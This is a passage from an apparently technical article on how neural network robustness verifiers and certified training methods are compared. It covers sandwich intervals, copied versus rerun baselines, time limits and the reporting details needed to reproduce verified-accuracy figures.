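| MNIST, 0.1 | Dvijotham | 95.56% | 94.33% | Dvijotham's, by at least 1.18 points |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Mirman | 96.60% | 94.33% | Probably Mirman's |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Wong | 80.29% | 89.79% | "+RS", by at least 0.76 points |
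| MNIST, 0.3 | Wong | 56.90% | 80.68% | Open |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Mirman | 82.00% | 80.68% | Open |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wong | 53.89% | 45.93% | Wong's, by at least 6.10 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Mirman | 52.20% | 45.93% | Open, but leaning towards Mirman's |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wong | 21.78% | 20.27% | Open |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Dvijotham | 26.67% | 20.27% | Probably Dvijotham's |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mirman | 35.20% | 20.27% | Very probably Mirman's |

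Only four of the eleven comparisons are conclusive. The largest gap in favour of "+RS", almost 24 points over Wong's network on MNIST at ε = 0.3, is inconclusive. The table has no PGD accuracy for Wong's network, so the only upper bound on its robust accuracy is its ordinary accuracy of 85.13%, which is higher than any robust accuracy "+RS" could have. The "+RS" network has 2,378 more proofs and is probably more robust, but the published figures don't establish that.

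At ε = 0.2 a smaller gap is conclusive because Xiao and colleagues also measured accuracy under attack. None of the other groups had published a result at this radius, so Xiao and colleagues trained a network with the public code of Wong and colleagues. Its accuracy under a PGD attack was 89.03%, which is below the verified accuracy of "+RS". This conclusion applies only to the network that Xiao and colleagues trained, since Wong and colleagues might have tuned the training better.

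### How papers compare verifiers

*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) reports that papers introducing a new verifier usually test it on a few benchmarks, often built for that purpose, and that it is often unclear how they chose the competing tools. Several tools have therefore been described as the state of the art without being compared directly.

König, Annelot Bosman, Holger Hoos and Jan van Rijn compared eight complete verifiers on 79 networks from earlier work, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. They sampled 100 images per network and used a radius of 0.012, or about 3/255, for the main results. Each run had a time limit of 3,600 seconds. The five CPU tools had one core and 3 GB of memory per run, and the three GPU tools had a GTX 1080 Ti. They ran every tool with its default settings, as most users would, whereas developers tune their tools for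 the annual competition.

König counts an image as solved if a verifier returned either a proof or a counterexample, so similar solved shares can hide very different robustness. These are the pooled results of the three GPU tools on ReLU networks, with 2,500 images for each dataset:

| Dataset | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.3% | 2,180 | 128 | 87.2% to 94.9% |
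| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 102 | 2,262 | 4.1% to 9.5% |

A reader who mistook the solved share for verified accuracy would think the CIFAR-10 networks slightly more robust than the MNIST ones. The lower ends of the two intervals should also be read with some caution. König notes that verifiers sometimes contradict each other, and seems to have counted such cases as proofs because some tools return no counterexample to check. A sandwich interval should leave these cases undecided.

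The tools differed widely in which images they solved. On the MNIST ReLU networks, the five CPU tools together solved 1,913 of the 2,500 images, but only 42 were solved by all five. VeriNet solved the most, 1,799, but only 16 of those were images that none of the other four solved. Neurify solved 871, including 26 that none of the other four solved. On CIFAR-10, no image was solved by all five CPU tools.

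Dividing the time limit between two verifiers can work better than giving it all to one. On CIFAR-10, Neurify alone solved 915 images with 3,600 seconds per image. Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 when each verifier had 1,800 seconds per image.

Much of the difference between tools comes from causes other than search, such as whether a tool can process the network. On the CIFAR-10 ReLU networks, each CPU tool failed on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 images with an error other than a timeout or running out of memory, usually because it couldn't process the network. When nnenum ran out of memory on many MNIST images, König raised the tool's memory limit from 3 GB to 30 GB, but most of those runs then timed out.

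The effect of the time limit depends on the networks. To compare tools at equal rental cost, König cut the GPU tools' limit by a factor of 46.9, to about 77 seconds. With the shorter limit, α,β-CROWN solved 2,245 images on the MNIST ReLU networks, down from 2,247. BaDNB, another GPU tool, solved 2,217 on CIFAR-10, down from 2,332. The ranking of tools also changed with the radius. On MNIST, Marabou was behind most of the other CPU tools at small radii but level with them or ahead at large ones. A table made at one radius is therefore weak evidence about which verifier to use at another.

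### The same network under three certification methods

Certified training uses provable bounds so that a verifier can later prove more images robust. Papers on it call verified accuracy "certified accuracy". Mao and colleagues report that these papers often copy older results because rerunning them takes a lot of computation, even though the older results came from a different verifier and time limit.

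Mao and colleagues show how much the choice of certification method matters by applying three methods to the same CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255. The fastest, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. For y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, the sum lies between −2 and 2, the ReLU between 0 and 2, and y between 0 and 2. CROWN-IBP tightens these ranges with straight-line bounds. MN-BaB is a complete verifier based on branch and bound, and they ran it only on the images that the faster methods couldn't certify as robust.

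| Training method | Proved by IBP | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved with MN-BaB | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The order under IBP is the reverse of the order under MN-BaB. MTL-IBP is last under IBP and first under MN-BaB because its training loss is a weighted mix of the loss under a PGD attack and the worst-case loss according to IBP, with a weight of only 1% on IBP at this radius. The resulting network is robust on many images, but its interval bounds are far too loose to prove it.

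The last two columns give a sandwich interval for each network. MTL-IBP's interval, 64.41% to 67.69%, is entirely above IBP's, so the MTL-IBP network is certainly more robust than the IBP network, even though it has the lowest figure in the first column and IBP has the highest. The intervals for SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP overlap, so the table doesn't show which of the three is the most robust.

The choice between two complete verifiers mattered far less. Mao and colleagues also ran OVAL, and the two tools differed in which images they could prove on only 15 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. König's results show a much larger difference between MN-BaB and BaDNB, which is part of the OVAL framework. Those two differed on at least 693 of 2,500 images on the CIFAR-10 ReLU networks. But König ran the tools with default settings on many network designs, some of which they couldn't process. Mao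 and colleagues used one design that both tools support, and trained it to be provable. Swapping complete verifiers may be harmless under those conditions, but a reader can't assume it in general.

### Copied and rerun baselines

Mao and colleagues also retrained the older methods in their common library, with tuned settings, and reported their results next to those from the original papers. Retraining changed the ranking of some methods. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, CROWN-IBP's verified accuracy rose from the published 17.93% to 22.14%, and SABR's rose from 20.46% to 20.96%. The retrained SABR network has an attack accuracy of 21.16%, which is below CROWN-IBP's new verified accuracy, so the retrained CROWN-IBP network is certainly more robust on these images.

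On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best recent method had a published lead of 0.52 points over IBP, which shrank to 0.15 points. Even the smaller lead may be due to chance, since over three training runs with different random seeds, IBP averaged 93.82% and TAPS 93.90%, with standard deviations of about 0.1. The published figures were the best of three runs, while the main results of Mao and colleagues come from one run with a fixed seed, so a direct comparison favours the published figures.

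Better verification isn't the main reason for these gains. For IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, the published figure was 93.10%, the same settings in the new library gave 93.18%, and further tuning gave 93.80%. Mao and colleagues say the causes can't be fully separated. They also appear to have tuned on the images they report results for, which may make their own figures slightly too high.

Rerunning a baseline doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In another test, Mao and colleagues trained a smaller five-layer network with their own library and with the public code of De Palma and colleagues, using settings tuned for a larger network. With De Palma's code, MTL-IBP's verified accuracy was almost ten points higher than IBP's, at 91.45% against 81.81%. With Mao's library, IBP was ahead, at 92.88% against 92.49%.

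Ten entries in the same results can mislead without their footnote. They give the verified accuracy of adversarially trained networks as "≈ 0" because the verifier proved none of the first 10 images robust within 1,000 seconds each. Zero out of 10 is compatible with a verified accuracy of up to 28% by the Wilson method. One of these networks has an attack accuracy of 98.97% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, so its robust accuracy could be almost anything. If a later paper copied the entry as "0%", ten timeouts would look like evidence that the network is not robust.

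### What the papers state about their runs

Three of these works describe their runs in enough detail to compare item by item:

| | Xiao and colleagues | König | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test points | All 10,000, or the first 1,000 or 100 | 100 sampled images per network; indices not stated | Full test set, or the first 10 |
| Attack | PGD with 40 steps; step size not stated | Whatever each verifier includes | PGD plus MN-BaB's own search, or AutoAttack; number of steps not stated |
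| Verifier | The one by Tjeng and colleagues, version not stated, with Gurobi 7.5.2 | Eight tools, with software versions or code commits | IBP, CROWN-IBP and MN-BaB; versions not stated |
| Time limit | 120 s for solving, or 3,600 s for one network | 3,600 s | 1,000 s; stages covered not stated |
| Hardware | 8 Xeon cores, 8 to 32 GB | One Xeon core with 3 GB, or a GTX 1080 Ti | RTX 2080 Ti or L4 |
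| Timeouts | Count as not robust | Count as unsolved | Count as not robust |
| Older results | Copied, except for one rerun | All rerun | Copied and rerun, side by side |

Two papers from 2026 use α,β-CROWN with the same nominal limit of 1,000 seconds, but the limit allows different amounts of search. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* allows 1,000 seconds per image, of which at most 400 can go to branch and bound. Most of its runs used a slice of a GPU, but some of the harder settings, such as CIFAR-10 at 2/255, used a whole A100 or H100. Rows of its results can therefore reflect different amounts of computing power.

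*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* sets a limit of 1,000 seconds of elapsed time for its seven-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. It keeps α,β-CROWN's standard configuration so that tuning the verifier doesn't favour one training method. However, the batch size was the largest the hardware could hold, from 16 on TinyImageNet to 1,024 on MNIST, so the same time limit on a smaller GPU might leave more images undecided.

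Readers also can't tell from a stated time limit how each run ended. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the results of Mao and colleagues imply that 328 images had neither a proof nor a counterexample. Running these one after another for the full 1,000 seconds each would have taken 328,000 seconds, but the reported time for the whole test set is about 270,000. On TinyImageNet, the 76 undecided images would have taken 76,000 seconds, but the reported total is 5,100. Perhaps several runs shared the GPU, many ended early for another reason, or the reported times contain a mistake.

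### What a reader needs to rebuild the interval

Each of these problems comes from missing information. For example, the table by Xiao and colleagues lists Mirman's network on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary accuracy of 54.20%, a PGD accuracy of 40.00% and a verified accuracy of 35.20%. With 500 images, these percentages are 271 correctly classified images, 200 that survived PGD and 176 with a proof. If all three figures cover the same images, 300 are broken and 24 undecided, and the robust accuracy on the 500 images is between 35.2% and 40.0% at ε = 0.03.

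That is as far as the table goes. The original paper may supply more, but a reader who has only this entry is limited in the following ways, or would be if the table had left out the counts or the radius:

| Item | What its absence prevents |
|---|---|
| Number of proved, broken and undecided points | Finding the width of the interval. From the ordinary and verified accuracy alone, anywhere from 0 to 95 images could be undecided. |
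| Indices of the points | Comparing the network with "+RS" on the same 500 images, although Xiao and colleagues verified "+RS" on all 10,000. |
| ε and preprocessing | Knowing which box the proofs cover. Without the footnote, 35.20% would pass for a result at 8/255. |
| Attack settings | Judging whether a stronger attack might break some of the 24 undecided images. |
| Verifier, version and settings | Repeating the run, or checking whether a bug discovered later affects the 176 proofs. |
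| Time limit and the stages it covers | Telling whether the 24 images ran out of time or the method had simply failed on them. |
| Machine, including memory | Choosing a comparable limit on another computer. |
| Result for each point | Adding another verifier's proofs, running a paired test, or finding an image with contradictory verdicts. |

Preprocessing belongs on the list because many programs rescale images before passing them to the network. Mao and colleagues, for example, subtract the average pixel value on CIFAR-10 and divide by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.03 measured after this step would be about 0.0075 on the original scale, or 1.9/255, so the same number in a table could describe a box with sides a quarter as long.

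The denominator belongs there too, because Bosman and colleagues point out that some studies leave misclassified images out of robust accuracy. If Mirman's group had done so, its 176 proofs would have given a robust accuracy of 64.9% (176 of 271).

A paper that compares training methods should also state how many networks it trained with each method and how it chose the one it reports. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a higher accuracy comes from a better method or a favorable random seed.

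Most of this fits in one small file, with a line for each test point giving its index, verdict, running time and the reason the run ended. If the counterexamples are saved, others can replay them. If the paper is short of space, the most useful items to print are the three counts, the radius and the time limit, which give the interval and show how much effort went into it.
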